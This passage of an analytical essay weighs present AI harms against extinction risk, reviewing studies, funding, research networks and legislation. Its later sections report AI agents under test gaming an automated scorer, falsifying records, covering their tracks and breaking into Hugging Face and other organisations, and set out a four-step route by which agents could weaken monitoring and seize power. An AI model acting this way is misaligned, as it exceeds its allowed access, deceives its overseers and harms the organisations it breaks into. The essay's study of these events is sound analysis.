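| 3 | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

One result does suggest distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). The narrow miss alone doesn't justify dismissing this result, but Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt it. Study 3 used the same ten-point scale with a larger sample and found a small rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one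 in Study 2. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it couldn't rule out an effect in Britain.

Hoes and Gilardi report that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious summary than their title. That seems right for what they measured. But participants didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm, since they could rate both a ten. In Studies 1 and 2, Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings, which are closer to a real choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the three ratings.

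Because the control group read no headlines, the experiments measure the effect of adding stories about extinction to what a reader already knows. They also can't show whether an editor with room for one story on AI runs the one about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software, or whether a senator who has met with worried scientists has less time for people whom an algorithm has cut off from benefits. Those effects could be large even if ordinary readers' concerns never changed.

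Grunewald's search data cover a longer period but are harder to interpret. In a simple statistical model, when searches about extinction from AI rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. For most other topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. He admitted that the model probably left out other causes. Prominent critics of AI companies also seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, when extinction was most in the news.

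The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Environmentalists seldom complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss, but Grunewald thought this might be because almost all of them care about both.

### Money

Grunewald found that two major funders of work on present harms kept giving after the risk of extinction from AI became news. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so money awarded in August 2023 may reflect their views from before the extinction statement.

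More recent figures are larger but hard to compare. Loi and colleagues, who think concern about the far future gets too much money, say Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. They also mention Britain's Alignment Project, which has money from governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropists. On the other side, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years for work on areas including AI's effects on democracy, jobs and education. The $500 million is a pledge rather than a total of grants, and it covers a much broader programme, some of which has little to do with the harms discussed here.

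To know whether one concern takes money from the other, we would need to know what each donor would otherwise have funded, which even perfect totals wouldn't show. Open Philanthropy also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so a dollar it moves out of alignment research might well go to malaria rather than to work on present AI harms. If the Ford Foundation lost interest in AI, it would probably spend more on other kinds of social justice. The two budgets may therefore hardly compete, even though each is limited.

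The two concerns are more likely to compete for resources inside AI companies. Lazar and Nelson complained of reported cuts to the teams that dealt with existing products. If the same executives were paying for safety research, the money may have moved from present harms to catastrophic risk, but it may equally have gone to the next product. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, want companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safer and studying its effects on society, which would give both concerns more money.

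### Researchers

Researchers' time is harder to share between the two concerns than money, because someone trained to study discrimination can't immediately start work on loss of control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart safety and ethics researchers are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then examined who had written papers together, leaving out authors with only one paper in the set.

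Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Of the pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% were connected within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random.

The fields may be less separate than this suggests. About half of the authors with at least two papers (51%) counted as mixed because they had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 52.9% with random labels, so most of this concentration would appear in any network of this shape. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whose work.

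If few people work in both fields, a new grant for research into deception is unlikely to take anyone away from a study of hiring software. Competition is more likely over students, who haven't specialised yet, but both fields could recruit students who would otherwise work on something else. Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers are only 6.3% of those they started with, so both fields could double in size by replacing about 7% of the other work at these conferences.

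### Legislative time

Legislators' time is perhaps the resource most likely to be scarce, because a committee can hear only so many witnesses. Grunewald's main evidence was that lawmakers in Washington kept working on present harms in 2023. Biden's order dealt with them at length, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. He counted Britain's AI safety summit as weak evidence that the two concerns do compete, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. But he thought it natural for an international meeting to discuss global dangers and leave discrimination to national governments. The evidence from Washington is now dated, because Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and most of the bills never became law.

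Loi and colleagues describe a more direct route to influence. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about catastrophe had access, but not that anyone else lost it. The Senate then held nine forums on AI, one of which was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright.

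Advocates of laws on present harms have also had setbacks that had nothing to do with worries about extinction, such as the European Union's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI. A campaigner trying to reverse that delay would gain little if everybody stopped talking about superintelligence.

### Refusing to rank

Some people think ranking the two concerns is a mistake. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that each side has reason to use the other's work. Policies and collaborations that begin with privacy or bias may affect how people handle much more powerful systems later, and people working on present harms could benefit from the forecasting and contingency planning done by those working on long-term concerns.

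Brauner and Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, go further and argue that the two kinds of harm share causes. Developers can't yet make AI reliably do what they intend, and competition rewards companies for releasing products before testing them properly. Besides the shift in spending, they propose public oversight of data and computing power, independent audits, and human control of critical decisions.

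Problems with common causes may still need different remedies, though. A benefits agency's risk model needs very little computing power, so a government that monitored only the largest training runs would miss it. Audits are a more promising shared remedy, but testing for racial bias requires different tests from checking whether a system hides its aims. Brauner and Chan accept that the two concerns sometimes require different work.

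*Bridging the gap*, by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposes that the two sides cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which people accept the same policy for different reasons. Mandatory audits could win support this way, but as with a shared limit on training runs, the two sides would disagree again over what to inspect first.

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) bases its answer on corporate risk management. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the failure of its whole business model, and competent managers do both. A company can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it, and its effort should be proportionate to the risk.

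This is sensible advice, but it still requires ranking the risks. Sætra and Danaher use a chart of likelihood and impact to decide which risks to deal with first. They tentatively put extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact. To decide what effort is proportionate, a government would need to know how unlikely extinction is, which is what people disagree about. Sætra and Danaher also grant that if attention is scarce, critics could conclude that it is right to suppress some talk of extinction. They think the two sides could at least discuss whether attention is scarce, but doubt that the fiercest critics would be willing to.

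The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether the two concerns are separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In the second, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. Loi and colleagues suggest a similar path, in which human rights violations erode democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against larger threats. They consider this path about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

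If Kasirzadeh is right that present harms can add up to a slow collapse, faked videos that destroy trust in an election are both a present harm and a small addition to catastrophic risk, so work against them reduces both. This makes the contrast between present harms and catastrophe much less sharp. But it doesn't give every victim the same priority. The Dutch benefits affair might rank high because it damaged trust in the state, while one singer's faked pictures might rank low, though she was wronged too. The probability of a slow collapse is also no easier to check than that of a sudden one, and someone who believes in both kinds of catastrophe still has to divide her money between them.

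These proposals therefore make the choice between the two concerns rarer, but they don't remove it. Suppose a foundation has $10 million, and a new auditing body would cost $4 million and do more per dollar for both concerns than any other option. The foundation should fund it first, whichever concern it prioritizes. That leaves $6 million and two applications, one from lawyers for people wrongly accused of fraud because of an algorithm and one from researchers studying deception in AI. If each needs the full $6 million, the foundation has to turn one down.

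## Which grounds survive if AI is highly capable

A foundation that funds lawyers for people wrongly accused of fraud rather than researchers who study deception in AI could appeal to justice, certainty, identifiable victims, tractability or democratic legitimacy. None of these reasons is explicitly about what AI can do. So if the foundation came to believe that AI will soon outperform people at almost any cognitive task, it might expect all five to remain as strong.

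The table separates the assumption that AI is highly capable from the further assumption that catastrophe is likely. Justice and certainty have two rows each because people mean different things by them.

| Reason for putting present harms first | If AI is highly capable | If catastrophe is also likely |
|---|---|---|
| Justice: the victims are badly off | Unaffected | Weak, because a catastrophe would kill badly off people too |
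| Justice: wrongdoers owe repair | Unaffected | Unaffected, but binds only wrongdoers |
| Certainty: catastrophe is improbable | Needs evidence that people can control such AI | Fails |
| Certainty: it is better to be sure of helping | Unaffected | Holds for small grants, but not for large policies |
| Identifiable victims | Unaffected | Holds for small grants, but hardly for large policies |
| Tractability | Depends on what safety work can achieve | Needs a much bigger advantage |
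| Democratic legitimacy | Depends on what the public wants | Supports limits on AI companies at least as much |

Assuming that AI is highly capable doesn't by itself refute any of these reasons for putting present harms first. The assumption that catastrophe is likely weakens them more.

Tractability is a partial exception, because fast progress can shorten the useful life of a repair. In the earlier example, fixing a benefits agency's software averted 1,000 harms because the agency would keep using it for ten years. If the agency buys a new system after two years, the same repair averts only 200. A rule that lets parents see their files would outlast both systems, so someone who expects rapid progress should probably favor repairing institutions over repairing software.

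### What follows when AI improves

Better AI could, but won't necessarily, make a catastrophe more likely, make it happen sooner, change what people can do about it, increase present harms, or change what the public wants.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the usual argument that an AI catastrophe is probable, which is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals will try to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to care so little about such things that it was willing to permanently disempower humanity to achieve its goals. Systems do learn wrong goals in training. For example, one that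 learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But Thorstad says that no known example is close to being misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe, and he expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently during a long task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though they had recognised that doing so was outside their assigned tasks. But the agents were cheating on a test, which is very different from wanting to rule the world, so Thorstad's main objection still stands.

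Better AI may also bring a catastrophe sooner without making it more likely. Suppose the risk stays at 10%, but dangerous systems arrive in 2030 instead of 2045. A research programme that needs ten years would then finish too late to help, while a safeguard that engineers can install within months would be as useful as before.

More capable AI can also help people investigate the danger, but relying on it can make their findings less trustworthy. The outside researchers who investigated the July attack had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in it, because reading the records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They didn't notice the model lying, but weren't confident that they would have. One of them said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs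 were kept on a short leash* that the AI doing the analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.

Present harms can grow too. In September 2026, the security firm GreyNoise reported that attackers had used AI to target widely used print-management software. According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, the campaign compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attackers gained administrator control at one American high school within seven minutes, though they did not gain it at most victims. Defenders can use such systems too, so whether the harm grows depends on who uses them first and how quickly victims repair their software. Schools tend to do this slowly.

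Many members of the public don't believe what AI companies say about their own models. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the July attack a public-relations story meant to convince investors and regulators that OpenAI's technology is powerful. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejected the idea that it was a marketing stunt, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up dealing with law enforcement. Platformer's argument is stronger, though a company can still exploit an embarrassing accident. The attack did give some American politicians a reason to act. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to require companies to report such incidents, which they currently do voluntarily. That would help both the organisations that AI agents have already broken into and people worried about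 extinction, so even a clear change in public opinion might not favour putting either present harms or extinction risk first.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The funder in the earlier example can avert, with certainty, 1,000 grave present harms, each as bad as a death. Suppose her alternative removes one ten-thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. If the risk is 0.1%, the alternative saves 0.001 × 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800 expected lives, so averting the present harms is the better choice. If the risk is 10%, the alternative saves 80,000 expected lives and is the better choice, unless she gives each present harm at least 80 times the weight of a death in the catastrophe.

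The two actions are equally good when

risk of catastrophe = (harms averted × weight of each) ÷ (8 billion × share of the risk removed)

With her figures, this is 0.125%, or 1 in 800. These inputs are illustrative, and people know least about the share of the risk that the alternative removes. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk at which the two actions are equal |
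|---|---|
| None | 0.125% |
| Present victims count three times, and victims of the catastrophe twice on average | 0.19% |
| The alternative removes a hundred-thousandth of the risk | 1.25% |
| The first action averts 10,000 present harms | 1.25% |
| Squared probabilities, applied to how the world turns out | 0.06% |
| Squared probabilities, applied to the difference she makes | None: present harms always win |

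Greater AI capability need not change the ranking if it increases both the risk and the present harms she could avert. If it raised the risk from 0.1% to 1% and multiplied those present harms by ten, she should still put present harms first, by 10,000 to 8,000.

Giving extra weight to the worse off raises the threshold only a little. If half the people a catastrophe would kill are as badly off as the present victims, they get the same extra weight. However large that weight is, a present victim can't count for more than twice as much as the average victim of the catastrophe, so the threshold can't rise above 0.25%. At a 10% risk, she needs a present victim to count for 80 times as much. That would require fewer than one in 80 of the people the catastrophe would kill, or 100 million, to be as badly off as the present victims, but several times that number live in extreme poverty.

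Tractability moves the threshold much further. If a reader thinks the alternative removes only a millionth of the risk, the threshold is 12.5%, so she can believe that catastrophe has a 10% chance and still put present harms first. If better research methods made the alternative ten times as effective, she would have to change her mind, even if the danger stayed the same.

A funder who wants to be sure that she personally does some good is harder to persuade. If she squares probabilities, she prefers to avert the present harms until the alternative lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 2,800, since 8 billion × (1/2,828)² is 1,000. An action that removes a ten-thousandth of the risk lowers that probability by at most 1 in 10,000, however high the risk is, so only a much more effective safety project could change her choice.

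Other people reject the calculation altogether. A state that owes compensation has to pay it whatever the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the funder has no authority to decide for everybody can accept every figure in the table and still object to her deciding. Someone who refuses to add up small complaints can also accept the figures and reject the conclusion, at least when only a single grant is at stake. None of these positions depends on AI being weak or catastrophe being improbable, but an ordinary foundation can't use the duty of repair or the demand for authority to choose which grant to make.

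### AI agents that broke into real organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

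The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how an automated scorer would judge them, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small-scale falsifications by the agents. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

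OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour around the attack over a few weeks, and nearly all the records the investigators read came from a single week. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and didn't assess its safeguards. OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published, though Wijk and colleagues say this left out nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. According to The Indian Express, the agents had been breaking into various systems for about two months before anyone realised, so the investigation covered the best-known part of a longer episode.

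By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 other organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. It still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it had found. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models got into real systems during tests (Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* lists the cases). All three attributed this to test environments wrongly left connected to the internet. In October, India's computer emergency response team reported that agents run by AI developers had read Indian organisations' business records, including personal and confidential material, without any of those organisations noticing.

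Some of the victims were public bodies. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files in a database of Medicare statistics. According to the article, OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until three months after detecting the activity. The article also says that OpenAI's agents posted 53 user-uploaded images on public websites, and that the company can't identify whose they were.

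The known cases may be a small sample. Before the July attack, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from several large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches.

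### Loss of control as a present harm

It would be better to count harm from any AI system that can act on the outside world as a present harm, whether or not a company has released the system. The term usually refers to harms from deployed systems, and many of these agents were still under test, but that distinction makes no difference to an organisation whose records an agent has read. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test their models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

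Loss of control, in the limited sense of agents doing damage that nobody asked for or authorised, is therefore already a present harm. The permanent loss of control that would be a catastrophe is not. (A kitchen fire is a present harm even in a city that will never burn down.)

This makes it harder to rank work by whether it addresses present harms. Someone who puts present harms first now has a reason to fund better containment of agents, mandatory reporting and help for organisations that agents have broken into. A funder worried about extinction might pay for much the same work. The two would still disagree about how much to spend, because the damage so far is modest. Reading a company's records without permission is wrong, but the Dutch tax authority did more harm by ruining thousands of families, and a funder who looks only at present harms should probably help those families first.

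The duty of repair applies easily to the new incidents. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", and Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, notes that many observers took this as an attempt to shift blame from the company's executives and engineers to its AI. Whatever the agents were trying to do, OpenAI owes the victims repair, because its people decided to run the agents with the safeguards they had, and the company has admitted that earlier warning signs could have led it to respond sooner. The users whose images its agents posted also have a claim, but OpenAI can't tell which users to compensate. These users have already been harmed, yet they are no more identifiable than the patients whom a hospital audit would save.

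### Whether the incidents are evidence of catastrophe

One of the investigators thinks that the July attack brought a catastrophe much nearer. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases typically involved a single agent changing a test or finding an answer file, while this one involved hundreds of agents working together on long projects and trying to cover their tracks. She describes a possible route from there:

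1. Agents keep themselves running secretly inside an AI company.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into the group, and weaken the company's monitoring.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to them, including the development of later models.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems, so the group can seize power.

She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, and she isn't sure there will be another warning this clear. Her 50% expresses how large the change seemed to her. It isn't a probability of takeover or a measurement. Each later step could also fail, for instance if another company's security team noticed the intrusion, as Hugging Face's did.

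Narayanan and Kapoor see the same events mainly as a security failure. They say that OpenAI neglected known methods of control, restrictions that engineers place on an AI system from outside, and that these methods would have prevented the attack. They also think extra money for control would probably do more good than extra money for alignment. In their view, the attack fits the expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible while agents are still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm. But they don't consider control solved, and think it will keep up with better agents only if companies invest in it.

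Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of inflated claims about language models, wrote soon after the attack that the system hadn't set itself any high-level goals or tried to take over the world. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he also noted that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. He still called the attack a wake-up call and expected more like it. Greenblatt's finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people partly supports Marcus's reading. Cotra answers that the agents could easily have deceived human investigators if they had focused on them, because falsified records fool people as well as scorers. Cotra seems right about the agents' abilities, but this doesn't show that they would want to deceive people.

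Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, less than eight months before the attack, found none of the precursors of catastrophe he looked for: sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody could correct. He therefore ranked lost jobs, bias and concentrated power above superintelligence, arguing that these harms are observable while superintelligence is speculation.

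Some of his evidence was weak even then. He argued that returns were diminishing because yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. The July attack undermines his finding about strategic awareness more directly, since the agents divided up work, planned over several days and tried to work out how the scorer would judge them. However, the attack didn't show sustained self-improvement or kill anyone.

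El Louadi accepted that his data couldn't rule out later acceleration. He also argued that sixty years without any of these phenomena should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. By the same reasoning, seeing part of one of these phenomena should make them somewhat less sceptical. The size of the change depends on how much more likely such attacks would be in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Someone who thinks they would be three times as likely should raise a 0.1% estimate to about 0.3%, which is above the funder's threshold of 0.125%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that clumsy and visible failures are just as likely in a world that goes on to control its AI, in which case the estimate shouldn't change.

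## Whether these grounds carried the conclusion all along

Raising an estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 0.3% can change someone's priorities only if those priorities depended on the estimate. Many people who put present harms first give other reasons, such as injustice or the behaviour of AI companies. A critic may suspect that their real reason was that AI was weak, and that they began to talk about justice once AI had improved.

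This suspicion conflates the reasons people gave for their view, what caused them to hold it, and whether those reasons are good. Suppose a city councillor says in her speeches that she opposes facial recognition because it leads to wrongful arrests, but a quarrel with the police chief turned her against it. Whether wrongful arrests justify a ban depends on how often they happen and what the software achieves, and we could find that out without knowing anything about her.

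### Why the origin of a view still matters

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Even if every critic of the extinction statement had begun by underestimating AI, wrongful arrests would be just as bad, and the Dutch parents would still have a claim to compensation.

How someone arrived at a claim matters more when we have to take their word for it. Hardly anyone can check an estimate of the chance of extinction, so it would be important to know if a forecaster had picked her figure to please her colleagues. It matters less for an argument about what a state owes its victims, because anyone can think that through.

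Knowing what a view depends on also helps us predict who will change their mind. A councillor who opposes facial recognition because it makes mistakes may accept a more accurate version. One who objects to the police tracking people will probably like the accurate version even less.

Some conclusions are overdetermined, meaning that several reasons support them and each would be enough on its own. Suppose a woman plans to skip a party because she has flu and because her ex-husband will be there. If the flu clears up that afternoon, she will still stay at home, and it would be unfair to say that she had changed her story. But if she had never mentioned her ex-husband until she recovered, the hosts might wonder whether he had been a reason all along.

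### What the critics wrote

The easiest way to check whether the moral reasons came late is to read what people wrote earlier. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) criticised the race to build ever larger language models. After the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), published a reply by that paper's four listed authors. Lazar and colleagues answered the extinction statement in May 2023. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that August and revised it for print in 2024. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, made a similar case.

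The table sorts their main premises into moral ones, practical ones about what people can do or check, and ones about AI's capabilities or their timing.

| Text | Moral | Practical | Capability or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues, 2021 | People who gain least from language models bear much of the cost | Nobody can properly document such large datasets, and the race uses up research time | Language models don't understand language |
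| DAIR, March 2023 | Companies exploit workers and concentrate power, and those affected deserve a say | Laws can enforce transparency and make builders accountable | "Powerful digital minds" are imaginary |
| Lazar and colleagues, May 2023 | Present harm is concentrated, inequality will grow, and a democratic majority may not want such systems | We can reduce existing risks now | Runaway AI is "a way off yet" |
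| Bender and Hanna, article | AI firms enable discrimination, wage theft and wrongful arrests | Policy needs research that outsiders can check | Language models can't reason |
| Bender and Hanna, book | Police arrest innocent people, and pupils harass girls with deepfakes | Estimates of doom have no data behind them | Takeover by machines is a fantasy |

Bender helped write four of these five texts, so we can't tell from them how common this mixture of reasons is. But the moral reasons go back at least to 2021. That year, Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be underwater by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm of English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They cited an estimate that developing one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five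 tonnes a year for an average person.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did not rank present harms against catastrophe. The risks listed in its conclusion include stereotyping, extremism and wrongful arrest, but not extinction. So its reasons can't have been invented to defend such a ranking.

The 2021 paper also describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together according to how often they occur together, without understanding them. But some of the dangers in the paper don't depend on whether a model understands language, and they get worse as models get better. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and colleagues warned that more fluent translations could make such mistakes harder to notice. They also worried that extremists would use language models to fill message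 boards with imaginary supporters.

By 2023 the same moral reasons appeared alongside claims that the greater danger was not real. DAIR ends its statement by telling readers to focus on exploitation by AI companies instead of "imaginary" digital minds. If such minds existed and were dangerous, the exploitation would be just as wrong, but readers would need another reason to deal with it first. The statement's premise that builders are accountable for what their systems do would still apply, and it would make a company responsible for a catastrophe as well as for a biased chatbot.

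The article by Bender and Hanna has the same structure. It begins with wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, and contrasts them with an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". In the version now on Scientific American's website, they compare language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question. They also complain that nobody can test OpenAI's claims about solving new problems, because the company doesn't disclose its training data. That complaint is about missing evidence, so OpenAI could answer it by disclosing the data.

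*The AI Con* opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such figures fantasy and turn to Detroit, where police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched her to a car thief. She was eight months pregnant and started having contractions during her eleven hours in custody. Her case is a strong reason to restrict the software. But a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can agree with that and still reject putting present harms first, because the book excludes catastrophe from the comparison only by calling the estimates fantasy.

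### "A way off yet"

Lazar and colleagues accepted in May 2023 that AI had just made a leap forward, so they are harder to describe as capability skeptics. Their main argument goes like this:

1. Most people who signed the extinction statement believe that runaway AI is "a way off yet" and requires a scientific advance that nobody can anticipate.
2. "If this is so", we should give more weight to serious risks that are more urgent.
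3. Existing AI already causes much more concentrated harm, will make inequality worse, and threatens freedom in the hands of governments and companies. We can reduce these risks now.
4. So they should be our priority.

It isn't clear what "this" refers to. Lazar and colleagues may mean that the signatories' own beliefs don't justify treating extinction as urgent. In that case, a signatory who expects dangerous AI within three years can reply that she doesn't hold those beliefs. Or they may mean that runaway AI really is far off, in which case the argument fails for anyone who thinks it is close. On either reading, the ranking depends on a condition about timing.

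Without that "if", the concentrated harm, the inequality and the chance to act now remain, and none of them depends on when runaway AI arrives. But Lazar and colleagues don't explain why these considerations would outweigh an imminent danger of extinction. Perhaps they thought they would, and had no need to argue it because they took the danger to be distant. We can't tell from the text what they would have written if they had expected that danger in 2027.

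Other arguments in their article assume that AI is fairly powerful. They say that a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably cause any harm we fear from a rogue AI, and much sooner. This is a good reason to worry about misuse, including catastrophic misuse. They also ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants godlike AI, which bears more on whether to build it than on which harms to deal with first.

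### Four explanations and what they predict

Someone may defend putting present harms first with both moral reasons and doubts about AI's capabilities, and there are several possible explanations for her view. Either the moral reasons or the doubts may have been enough to convince her. The doubts may have convinced her, with the moral reasons adding little. She may have relied on the doubts at first and on the moral reasons later. Or she may mainly be following her allies. These explanations predict different responses if she comes to accept that AI has become highly capable.

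| Explanation | What she said before | What she does after accepting the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined conclusion | Moral reasons as well as doubts about AI | Drops the doubts and keeps the ranking |
| Capability skepticism did the work | Doubts, perhaps with moral reasons | Gives up the ranking |
| Later change of grounds | Mostly doubts | Keeps the ranking and offers new reasons |
| Group loyalty | Whatever her allies said | Keeps the ranking until her allies change theirs |

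A change of grounds need not be dishonest, because people often find better reasons for things they already believe. The charge of changing grounds is wrong about Bender and Gebru, who were already writing about unfair burdens in 2021, but it may be true of others. Someone who wrote only about AI's mistakes until 2025 and has written only about democracy since should expect to be asked whether democracy was a reason for their conclusion all along.

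Choosing between the remaining explanations is harder, because a person has to accept the gain before we can learn anything from her reaction, and Bender hasn't accepted it. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) still puts "capabilities" and "reasoning" in quotation marks. She argues that developers infer broad abilities from a limited set of test questions, without a theory of how the system gets its answers. On her account, a language model repeatedly outputs a likely next word, and the people testing it mistake the result for reasoning.

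Bender's other statements from the first half of the year are similar. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) objects to calling AI an assistant or saying that it makes mistakes, because such language can hide its limitations. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that in January she said stories of AI ending humanity were far from current reality and immediate risks concerned her more. In May she told the BBC that companies' warnings about their products were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Meanwhile, the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, her podcast with Hanna, covered AI that processes emergency calls in Seattle and a journalists' strike over possible layoffs.

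Bender has therefore kept both her doubts and her concern for present harms. We would expect this if the doubts and her other arguments were each enough to support her conclusion, but also if it rested on the doubts alone. These statements predate the July attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show how she responded to it. Her objection to tests also seems weaker against the 81 previously unknown flaws that an OpenAI model found in Firefox, because a security flaw is real whether or not the software that found it was reasoning.

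After the July attack, Arvind Narayanan, one of Lazar's co-authors, conceded a point about where the danger arises. He still doesn't accept that catastrophe is likely, so we don't know what he would put first if he did.

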